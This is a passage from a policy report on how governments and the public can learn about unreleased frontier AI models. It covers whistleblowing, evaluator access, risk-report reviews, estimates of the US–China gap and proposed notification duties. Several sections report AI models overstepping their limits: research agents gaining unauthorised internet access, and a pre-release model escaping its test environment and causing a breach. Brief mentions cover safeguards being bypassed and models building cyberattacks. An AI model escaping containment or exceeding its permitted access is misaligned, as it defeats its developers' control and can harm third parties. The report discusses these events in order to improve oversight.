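An employee can tell the authorities about an unreleased model before it causes harm, without the developer's agreement. The team that saw agents getting onto the internet in May knew about it when no regulator did. But to report it, its members would have had to recognise the danger and decide that it justified going outside the company. California's whistleblower protections are narrow and might not have covered them.

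Embedded evaluators could give employees an easier way to raise concerns, but OpenAI's terms for Apollo limit this. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it, unless OpenAI approved that employee in advance. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say that OpenAI refused.

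OpenAI has legitimate reasons for such rules, which protect trade secrets and make evaluators less likely to publish a misunderstanding or a rumour. Under these rules, an employee who fears the company's reaction cannot safely use Apollo as a confidential contact. NPR reported that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, but OpenAI would then know who those employees were.

Resignations usually reveal less about particular models. When Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His statement was useful evidence about the company's priorities, but outsiders could not learn from it what any unreleased model could do. Former staff are generally still bound by confidentiality. Until Vox exposed the practice that month, OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it,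 or risk losing equity they had already earned.

Former employees can help outsiders interpret what a company publishes. Mowshowitz collected objections from former OpenAI safety researchers who considered the terms for embedded assessors unacceptable. Because they know which internal records and conversations matter, they can notice when the terms leave out access that would seem unimportant to someone who has never worked there.

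### System cards and risk reports

Developers also publish system cards, but normally not until the model comes out. Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks when it published the model's card. A model that the developer never announces may have no card, and outsiders learned of OpenAI's research model from a report on an incident instead.

A risk report can cover internal models more directly, because a developer can publish one without releasing a model. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined that claim with the help of non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support it.

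METR was judging the argument and the evidence for it, so this does not mean the risk was high. But it does show why outside review is useful. A reader with only Anthropic's report would have seen a confident conclusion and had no access to the additional material METR used.

The timing was less helpful, because METR published its review on 8 May, more than two months after the report. Anthropic's argument covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but by the time the review was public, Anthropic's staff had had access to the stronger Mythos Preview for ten weeks.

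METR published its reviews of the August risk report on a similar schedule, one on 20 October and another on 5 November. Reviews at this pace can influence how a developer handles its next model, but they are too slow to warn the public about a model that staff have just started using.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

Developers sometimes reveal problems with unreleased models that no outside victim has reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since removed live internet access from frontier training, and it uses its strongest models to continually test whether the barriers work.

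OpenAI had made a similar disclosure in July, the day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. It said a pre-release model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused that model too.

OpenAI's September response looks much better than its response before the breach. In June, on-call staff let a test continue after an alert. In September, the company paused its most important training work for eleven days, which must have been expensive. By disclosing the pause, it also showed outsiders that it was willing to bear that cost.

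But outsiders probably could not have detected the pause themselves. Customers can keep using existing products while training stops, and if a research model gets onto the internet without damaging anything, there is no victim to report it. OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be open that autumn because the breach had brought scrutiny from the press, Congress and other AI companies. A developer with no history of public incidents could pause a dangerous model for just as long, or decide not to pause it, without outsiders knowing.

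## What can be known about a foreign rival's unreleased models?

Outsiders can compare American and Chinese models once companies release them, but there seems to be no reliable public estimate of how the two countries' unreleased models compare. In late 2026, the best Chinese releases came roughly two to seven months after comparable American ones, depending on the skill and the test. The gap between unreleased models could be several months longer, or China could already have caught up, depending on how long each side has its models before releasing them.

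### What the published gaps measure

Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. They are a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts open-weight models about three months behind publicly available closed models, one of the lowest recent estimates. Raschka used an index from Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the best open-weight score. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

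The lag depends on the end date used. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it kept growing each day after that. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October, which would make the lag 52 days. Willison also notes that K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5.1 on a different Artificial Analysis index, where only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher.

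Open-weight models appear to lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a single score for cyber capability developed at Epoch AI, a research group. In October 2026, the top open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the best closed models had reached its score six to seven months earlier. For general capability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months over the period from January to May.

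Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs its own cyber tests, estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In December, its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well at attacking three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 had come out four and a half months before K3.1 Pro, so the gap had stayed about the same.

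All these figures could be too low if developers tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

The US government also tests Chinese models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall capabilities, and to Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older, in cyber capabilities. The gap was smaller in hacking than overall, the reverse of Epoch AI's results, so it isn't clear that Chinese models are further behind in hacking than in other skills.

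In July, CAISI and AISI together tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, before its weights were public. They gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to build attacks. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated company network with 32 steps to a full takeover, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5.

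UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the limits of these results. The testers could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and nobody was defending the simulated network. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models. The tests covered only the version that Moonshot offered to outsiders, and its staff may already have had a better one.

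### How internal models change the gap

Suppose an American developer releases a model with some capability, and a Chinese developer releases one with the same capability P months later. The American developer had the capability internally for L months before its release, and the Chinese developer had it for F months before its own. The American developer was therefore first by

true gap = P + L − F

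months. A negative result means that the supposed follower got there first. The table takes P from Raschka's figure of three months or the middle of Epoch AI's range for hacking. The values of L and F are illustrations, not estimates.

| Published gap (P) | Leader's time before release (L) | Follower's time before release (F) | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, general | 4 months | 0 | US ahead by 7 months |
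| 3 months, general | 4 months | 4 months | US ahead by 3 months |
| 3 months, general | 1.5 months | 5 months | China ahead by half a month |
| 6.5 months, hacking | 4 months | 0 | US ahead by 10.5 months |
| 6.5 months, hacking | 1.5 months | 5 months | US ahead by 3 months |

If American models are released three months before comparable Chinese ones, the United States could have a large lead, or China could have a small one. The three-month gap is accurate only if both countries' developers wait equally long between finishing a model and releasing it. China would be ahead if its developers waited over three months longer than American developers.

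The two values of L are realistic. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before partners did, and the public waited about four months for a comparable model. There is much less evidence about F. F can't really be zero, because a developer has to test a model before releasing it. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). But those two weeks came after the announcement, and F depends on the date when a developer's staff first used the model. Anthropic published that date for Mythos Preview,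 but Chinese developers don't seem to publish it for their models.

When L is known, the formula still gives an upper limit on the American lead, because F can't be less than zero. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview on 24 February, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes both models as strong at building complete cyberattacks on their own. If the two are comparable, Anthropic's lead in this skill was at most a little under six months, plus any time it had the ability before 24 February. If GLM-5.3 is weaker, the lead was longer.

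A developer can also release a weaker version of a model than the one it has internally. Before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot measured how well the model could write working attacks and deliberately reduced this ability (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This was responsible, but it means that tests of the released model, including AISI's comparison with Mythos 5, probably understate what Moonshot had internally. Moonshot has not released the model with that ability at full strength and may never do so.

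US officials can ask American developers about L under the voluntary arrangements, and Chinese officials can ask their own companies about F. Each government has to guess the other term in the sum, so each could honestly believe that it was ahead.

### Signals that do not depend on a release

Governments can look for other signs of what a rival has, such as its supply of chips and electricity, because the data centres that train and run large models need a lot of both. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. This sevenfold difference limits how large a model Chinese developers can train and how many copies they can run. The number of copies matters for a capability such as automated research, which needs many working at once.

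The national total of computing power is less helpful for judging one secret model. *China's Mythos Moment*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, notes that nobody has a high-confidence estimate of China's computing power. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not the chips inside it or how heavily they are used. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a congressional commission, put the value of the restricted chips that Chinese companies had smuggled in at billions of dollars.

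Better algorithms could escape this kind of monitoring altogether. If a laboratory finds a method that needs a seventh of the computing power for the same result, it can match a rival that has seven times as many chips, and its data centre looks the same as before. A country can also improve its models a great deal without training a new one from scratch. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that it built the model on GLM-5.2's base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training that follows the first long run. K3.1 Pro was likewise a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). An analyst waiting for signs of a huge new training run would have missed both. But Moonshot used substantially more computing power for this later training than it had for Kimi K3, so chips were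 still a limit.

Papers and patents are better evidence of new methods. They show what a laboratory's researchers understand and which problems they think worth solving, sometimes long before a product exists. A laboratory can stop publishing to hide an advance, but the lack of papers can also be a clue. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission and warned Stalin. The clue is stronger when publication stops across a whole field. If one AI company publishes less, it may only be protecting trade secrets, as most American developers already do.

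Hiring shows where a government or company is putting its best people. ChinaTalk considers personnel a likely weak point in keeping any Chinese project secret, because China has a limited number of leading AI researchers, who know one another and have often worked abroad. Colleagues would notice if several of them stopped attending conferences or moved to an unnamed employer. That would reveal that a project existed, but not whether it had succeeded. It also wouldn't reveal a discovery made by a few people who stayed in their usual jobs.

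Attempts to copy American models are some evidence of what Chinese developers lack. In 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from American models since 2024 (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). The companies allegedly used this output to train their own models. A company would presumably not do this if its internal models were already better at the same tasks, so the questions it asks the American models show which skills it wants.

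Copying also limits F. If a Chinese developer can learn a skill only from the answers of a public American model, it cannot have the skill before that model comes out. F is therefore no larger than P, and the true gap is at least L. On this assumption, the example in which China is half a month ahead is impossible, because it needs an F of five months and a P of three. However, the limit applies only to skills that the developer could not have reached independently. Records of suspicious customers would not reveal an original method or copying through undetected accounts.

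Spying is the most direct source. An informant in a laboratory, or access to its network, could provide test results, dates of first use or the model's weights. Spying is also the only one of these methods that could reliably reveal a purely algorithmic advance that its inventors kept secret. The public can't judge how well it works, because intelligence agencies rarely disclose what they have found in time for anyone to check. An informant may also know about one team's model but not another's. OpenAI's leaders failed to combine what different teams knew before the Hugging Face breach, so a foreign service with a single source could easily miss something equally important.

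### Why DeepSeek R1 surprised Washington

Governments can also fail to use the evidence they have. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, many American policymakers were shocked that China could build such a competitive model. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models.

Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) argue in the Hoover Institution paper *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that most AI researchers were not shocked, because publications, patents and commercial activity had shown Chinese progress as it happened. Officials missed it because they did not talk often enough to the researchers who followed this work. Langan Riekhof and Lin also blame a failure of imagination. Observers assumed that more advanced chips were always the answer, so they did not expect Chinese engineers, cut off from the best chips, to use software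 to get more out of the ones they had, a technique known for decades.

This evidence was ignored, and the remedies are fairly easy. Officials can meet researchers more often and ask what they would conclude from the published work. Langan Riekhof and Lin also suggest giving scientists and engineers a rival's constraints and asking how they would reach a particular capability. For example, a team could try to match a leading American model using only the chips that China probably has. If it succeeded, officials would know that a Chinese laboratory might have done so too, even without any sign that one had. The exercise would be less useful if the team thought like Americans with fewer chips, a mistake Langan Riekhof and Lin warn against.

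R1 is less useful for judging what missing evidence means, because DeepSeek wanted people to use its model and had published much of the work behind it. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that papers, patents and commercial activity give "ample early warning" of new technologies, and that today's open information makes new technologies less likely to come as a surprise. Both claims are reasonable for a company that wants recognition and customers, but they are much less reassuring about a laboratory that has decided to hide its best model.

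The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years earlier than American intelligence had expected. American aircraft detected radioactive debris from the test within days. The first successful test of an AI model releases no debris, so a rival could not detect it this way.

Analysts can also overestimate what a rival is hiding. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq still had programmes for weapons of mass destruction, partly because Saddam Hussein had deceived inspectors before. After the invasion, American forces found no such programme. If analysts assume that every silent Chinese laboratory is hiding a superior model, they could repeat that error, and the United States might cut back safety work to compete with a model that does not exist.

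### When secrecy pays

Whether outsiders learn about a capability depends partly on whether its owner wants them to. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long study how states in peacetime decide whether to reveal a secret military capability. Revealing it can bring benefits such as deterrence or political concessions, but it also warns a rival. They argue that the choice depends mainly on how well the rival could respond and on whether the state has other capabilities that could do the same job. A state should be most secretive about a capability that it cannot replace and that the rival could easily defeat after learning of it.

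A list of unknown software flaws can lose its value once revealed, because the software's maker can fix each flaw as soon as someone reports it. But a state might reveal that it has a powerful model for finding such flaws and still gain from using it, because it can keep the flaws secret and use the model to find more. A state has more reason to keep a new training method secret, since a rival could learn where to look from even a hint that the method exists.

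GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, kept its discovery of a practical method for public-key cryptography secret from 1973 until 1997. Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, found the method by building on an idea of his colleague James Ellis. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found essentially the same method, now called RSA, and made it public in 1977.

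Anyone comparing publication dates would have put GCHQ 20 years behind. In the formula, P is 20 years, L is close to zero because the American researchers published quickly, and F is 24 years. The true gap is minus four years, so GCHQ was actually four years ahead. The discovery took a few people and some mathematics, so there was no large machine to photograph or unusual electricity use to detect.

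GCHQ's secrecy kept it ahead of the public for only about four years, because outsiders found the method for themselves. By most accounts, GCHQ made little practical use of it in that time. Someone with a secret advance in AI might use it much faster, since a finished model can be useful at once. But rivals working on the same problem are likely to find similar answers, as DeepSeek did with olympiad mathematics.

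Hiding a model also limits its commercial reach. Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, warns Americans against assuming that China is running the same race as they are. He says American companies are competing to build the most capable systems, while China aims to spread cheap, good-enough models as widely as possible. If Lohn is right, Chinese companies gain little from hiding their models, and F should usually be short for them. But their incentives could change as models become more useful for hacking.

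Keeping a model from the public prevents some misuse, but it also gives foreign intelligence services another reason to break in. In April 2026, when only partners could use Mythos, Lohn told the commission that China could not try the model and would "have to steal it" to learn what it could do. He added that American AI companies were even more attractive targets because they held information about thousands of newly discovered software flaws.

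Lohn's wording was slightly too strong. Anthropic had published a long report on Mythos Preview, so Chinese officials could read about its capabilities, although they could not verify them. They could also wait, and within four months of the announcement Z.ai had a model with strong abilities of the same kind. But a government that fears an attack may not want to wait or to trust a rival's description of its own model. The United States would face the same problem if a Chinese laboratory withheld a model. American agencies would have to steal access, find an informant or rely on indirect signs.

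### Three scenarios for a Chinese Mythos

In July 2026, ChinaTalk described three possible outcomes for when a Chinese company builds a model as capable as Mythos. Its example was a hypothetical future Z.ai model called GLM 6.

In the first scenario, Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of the announcement. Security specialists learn only afterwards how well the model can hack, and Beijing adds cyber tests to its licensing rules for later models. In the second, ministries and state companies get the model first, as American partners did with Mythos Preview. Officials hesitate for months because nobody wants to be blamed for a release, and the public eventually gets a weakened version. In the third, the state keeps the real model for itself and uses it to hack poorly defended countries. Foreigners hear rumours and later notice more attacks.

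Four of the writers estimated how likely each outcome was.

| Writer | Open release | Trusted users first | Kept by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

The average combines the judgments of four colleagues who disagreed. Jordan doubted that the state could produce breakthroughs if it took over a laboratory, and thought Xi Jinping had learned this from his earlier crackdown on technology companies. Irene Zhang pointed to China's history of secret strategic projects, including its nuclear programme and the hidden industrial cities of the 1960s. She argued that a model is in many ways easier to hide than a factory, because so many companies are training AI systems that one more would not stand out. But she thought the state would still need to borrow researchers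 from a company such as Z.ai.

GLM-5.3 came out a month later, and events looked most like the first scenario, with a short delay. Z.ai warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, waited two weeks, and published the weights. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in that comparison, but CAISI had also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

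The release is good evidence that Beijing did not have a firm policy of withholding every model with such skills, but it is little evidence of whether the state has another, unannounced model. Irene expected the third outcome to be the most likely "even though we won't find out", so a lack of public evidence cannot be strong evidence against her prediction. Cyberattacks might eventually provide evidence, but investigators who find an unusually skilled attack still have to work out whether it came from a new model, a released one or a team of good human hackers.

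### Judging models by what they can do

*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the United States should worry less about how far behind China is and more about what Chinese models can do. A model that can carry out a cyber campaign on its own is dangerous even if an American model is better. CNAS thinks rankings make officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

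A test of GLM-5.3 supports this argument. Epoch AI gave the model security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used them to identify the flaws and build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. For Firefox's more than 200 million users, it makes little difference whether the best American models could have done the same six months earlier.

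The relative gap still matters for some decisions. Defenders with early access to a stronger American model can fix flaws before attackers have similar tools, and they can judge from the length of the lead how long they have. A government deciding how fast its own laboratories should go also cares who is ahead. CNAS's argument is more persuasive for defence, where the first question is whether a rival can do a particular kind of damage at all.

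CNAS's proposals for testing still depend largely on releases. In June, it complained that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late, and asked for assessments within 72 hours of a release. The government has since become faster but has not met that target. CAISI took 22 days to finish its work on GLM-5.2, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out after seven days. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared 34 days after Z.ai announced the model. Even an assessment within 72 hours of release would come too late if a Chinese ministry had already been using the model for a year.

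But a released model shows the minimum its developer can do. By August 2026 at least one Chinese company had a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and the Chinese state may have been able to use it before the public could. American defenders can plan for that much without knowing L or F.

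## What would a duty to notify the government require?

A duty to notify would require a developer to tell a government agency that a model or capability exists, but not to get permission to build or use it. Its drafters would have to decide what event triggers a notice, what the notice contains, who receives it and when it is due. The trigger matters most for internal models. If developers had to report a model when their staff started using it, officials could learn of it months before its release, and would also learn of models that are never released. The leading federal bill relies mainly on quarterly reports, which can arrive up to three months after staff start using a model.

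### The main proposals

The United States had a notification rule until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that California later adopted. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

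The order required companies to report their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected training and the weights from attack, and how the model performed in safety tests. They also had to report the location and total computing power of any very large cluster. Reports were due "on an ongoing basis", with no deadline for any particular report. The requirement did not depend on release, so it covered unreleased models as fully as public ones.

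In April 2025, Stix and colleagues proposed that developers write a system card before using a model internally and share it with selected staff and relevant government agencies. The card would cover the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards. They addressed the proposal to companies rather than lawmakers, and suggested that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return. Officials would therefore learn of a model before its internal use only if its developer chose to take part.

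The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a report that a developer would produce whenever it started using a "substantially more capable or riskier model" internally. The developer would have to argue that the use was safe. It could generally limit the report to its most capable or riskiest model, and would send details about the threat from insiders only to regulators. A single report is meant to satisfy the requirements of California, New York and the EU. The proposal's weak point is that the word "substantially" leaves the developer to judge whether a new model needs a report.

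*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August by Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers report on their research as well as their models. They would make confidential disclosures about the automation of AI research every quarter and after any material change. The government would publish a yearly report combining the companies' answers, and could order an examination of a company if it had cause. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the group promoted a framework on the same subject in October, while Jay Clayton's task force was at work. These disclosures could reveal that a model was rapidly increasing its developer's lead, even if it had caused no incident, but would not necessarily reveal that the model was good at hacking.

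Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply duties to a company once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a certain level, but they leave open what it would then have to report. Singer and colleagues' November 2026 advice on SB 53, also for the Carnegie Endowment, deals more with what happens once duties apply. They want California to decide early which companies to cover and how to sort information about incidents, and to build the capacity to verify companies' claims.

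The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They introduced it on 23 July, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

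| Proposal | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Training, or a plan to train, above 10^26 operations | Training plans, security, test results, computing clusters | Commerce Department | None for a particular report |
| Stix and colleagues | A plan to use a model internally | Capabilities, test results, safeguards | Selected staff and government agencies | Before internal use |
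| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Internal use of a substantially more capable or riskier model | Risks, safeguards and the case that use is safe | Existing regulators, with a public part | When internal use starts |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | The calendar, or a material change | How far AI automates the developer's research | Federal government, in confidence | Every quarter, and after a material change |
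| FRONTIER Act | The calendar, or an incident | Summary of internal-use risk, or details of the incident | Commerce Department | Three months, or 72 hours for an incident |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | The company's spending | Left open | Left open | Left open |

### What the FRONTIER Act would make developers report

The bill's main duty for internal models applies to "large" developers. A company is large if, together with its affiliates, it had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the previous three years. Every three months, it would have to send a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post. The wording closely follows California's and would also let a developer leave out the names of its models and the dates when staff started using them. A yearly registration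 statement would list the company's offices, owners and contacts, but not its models.

As in California, the revenue test leaves out companies that sell nothing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, values Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion, but the company would owe no quarterly summaries if it earned less than $50 million in three years. It would still have to report incidents, because that duty applies to anyone who has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

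The bill would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in a June draft. The 72 hours would start when the developer knew enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. Unlike California's law, the bill counts theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model as critical safety incidents even if nobody gets hurt.

The bill does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear when OpenAI would have had to notify the government in the case of the Hugging Face breach. If the agents' unauthorised internet access in late May counted, the report would have been due by about 29 May, six weeks before the break-in. If only the break-in counted, it would have been due on about 23 July, two days after OpenAI told the public.

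No clause sets a deadline for a developer to report a newly discovered dangerous capability. If a company's own test shows that a model can break a widely used form of encryption, but the company has not lost control of anything and nobody has been harmed, it could wait until the next quarterly summary to report the finding.

The bill partly fills this gap for the largest companies. A developer with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, whose work would cover internal use. The verifier would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months. It would also have to file an extra report within seven days of deciding that new capabilities had undermined its earlier findings, and refer any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. But these deadlines start when the verifier reaches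 its conclusion, so they are useful only if the developer shows the verifier its test results quickly.

The fines are higher than California's, at up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. In return, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this clause. State attorneys general could request the federal reports instead.

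### When notice would arrive

In a hypothetical example, a developer starts training a model on 1 January, which is day −90, and finishes on day 0. Staff begin using the model on day 10. On day 30 a test shows that it has a dangerous capability, and the developer releases it on day 120. The second quarter ends on 30 June, which is day 90.

| Trigger | Notice arrives | Internal use before notice | Warning before release | If the model is never released |
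|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | By day −90 | None | 210 days | By day −90 |
| First internal use | Day 10 | None | 110 days | Day 10 |
| Dangerous test result, reported within 72 hours | Day 33 | 23 days | 87 days | Day 33, if someone runs the test |
| Quarter's end | Day 90 | 80 days | 30 days | Day 90 |
| 30 days before release | Day 90 | 80 days | 30 days | Never |

In this example, quarterly reporting is no faster than the 30-day period in Executive Order 14409, but that depends on when training started. With a different start date, the quarterly notice could have arrived at any time from day 10 to about day 101.

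Quarterly reports can also miss the capability. A summary due on day 29 could mention the model but not the test result, because the test had not happened yet. The result would appear in the next summary, on about day 120, when the public already had the model.

In a notice sent before training, a developer can describe how much computing power it will use and how it will protect the weights, but nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. That is still enough for officials to check security before there are any weights to steal. On day 10, the developer can add who is using the model and what it may do without supervision. The developer can tell officials which skill to prepare for only after the test. If that skill is finding flaws in software, notice on day 33 instead of day 90 gives defenders 57 more days to make repairs before release.

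A sensible rule would require developers to send the government a short notice when staff start using a model, and an update within days of any dangerous test result. Internal use often starts gradually, so the rule could count from the first use outside the team that trained the model. Anthropic named the day its staff got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so a large developer can evidently keep such a record.

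If the developer never releases the model, only the last trigger in the table fails completely. The test result becomes a less dependable trigger, because a company with no customers has less reason to test a model for dangerous skills, and without a test it has nothing to report. The rule would need to require the test as well. Stix and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that before using a model internally, companies test whether it secretly pursues goals of its own.

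### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Developers can also notify the government without a legal duty to do so. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the cryptographic weaknesses, and both companies told the US government first.

Some others learned of the discovery before the public had a detailed account. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard about it from its American partner through classified channels, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The internet company Cloudflare was also briefed, according to its chief executive, Matthew Prince, whom Soghoian (2026) cites in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Neither source gives a date, so it is unclear who heard first.

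On 2 December, ONCD, NSA and CISA, the US agencies responsible for cyber policy, signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity, publicly warned that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and six other technology companies backed a faster move to newer standards the same day. The two developers issued their joint statement on 5 December.

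Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries, and the names of the models they had been testing. Their statement and the government's also left out which algorithms were weak. Some of this secrecy protects people, because a description of the methods would help attackers. The companies wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but without the dates, outsiders cannot tell whether that meant two days or two months.

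Anthropic had been much more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that Anthropic's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish the details without putting anyone at risk.

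In December, people outside the briefings had to guess what had been discovered. The NSA told operators of sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the list that the discovery might be an attack on a common type of elliptic curve, the mathematics behind much of today's web encryption. Prince advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought they were reading too much into the advisories.

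Soghoian worries that this uncertainty will make organisations rush their upgrades, which would cost more than planned ones and could take important systems offline. His concern is reasonable, especially since attackers can read the same guidance and draw the same inferences as Valsorda. Keeping the algorithms secret may therefore have protected systems less than keeping the methods secret.

The choice of recipient also mattered because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes, so a new weakness is useful to it as well as alarming. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses and had kept quiet, a question nobody can answer without access to classified information. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics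 of cryptography. Requiring the first notice to go to a civilian agency as well would make it harder for an intelligence agency to keep a discovery to itself.

On the whole, voluntary notice worked well. The government could coordinate a response, and defenders got a warning that didn't explain how to carry out attacks. But it worked only because two companies chose to report. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had told Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also wanted independent examinations before internal use, which goes well beyond notification.

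### Thresholds and ways around them

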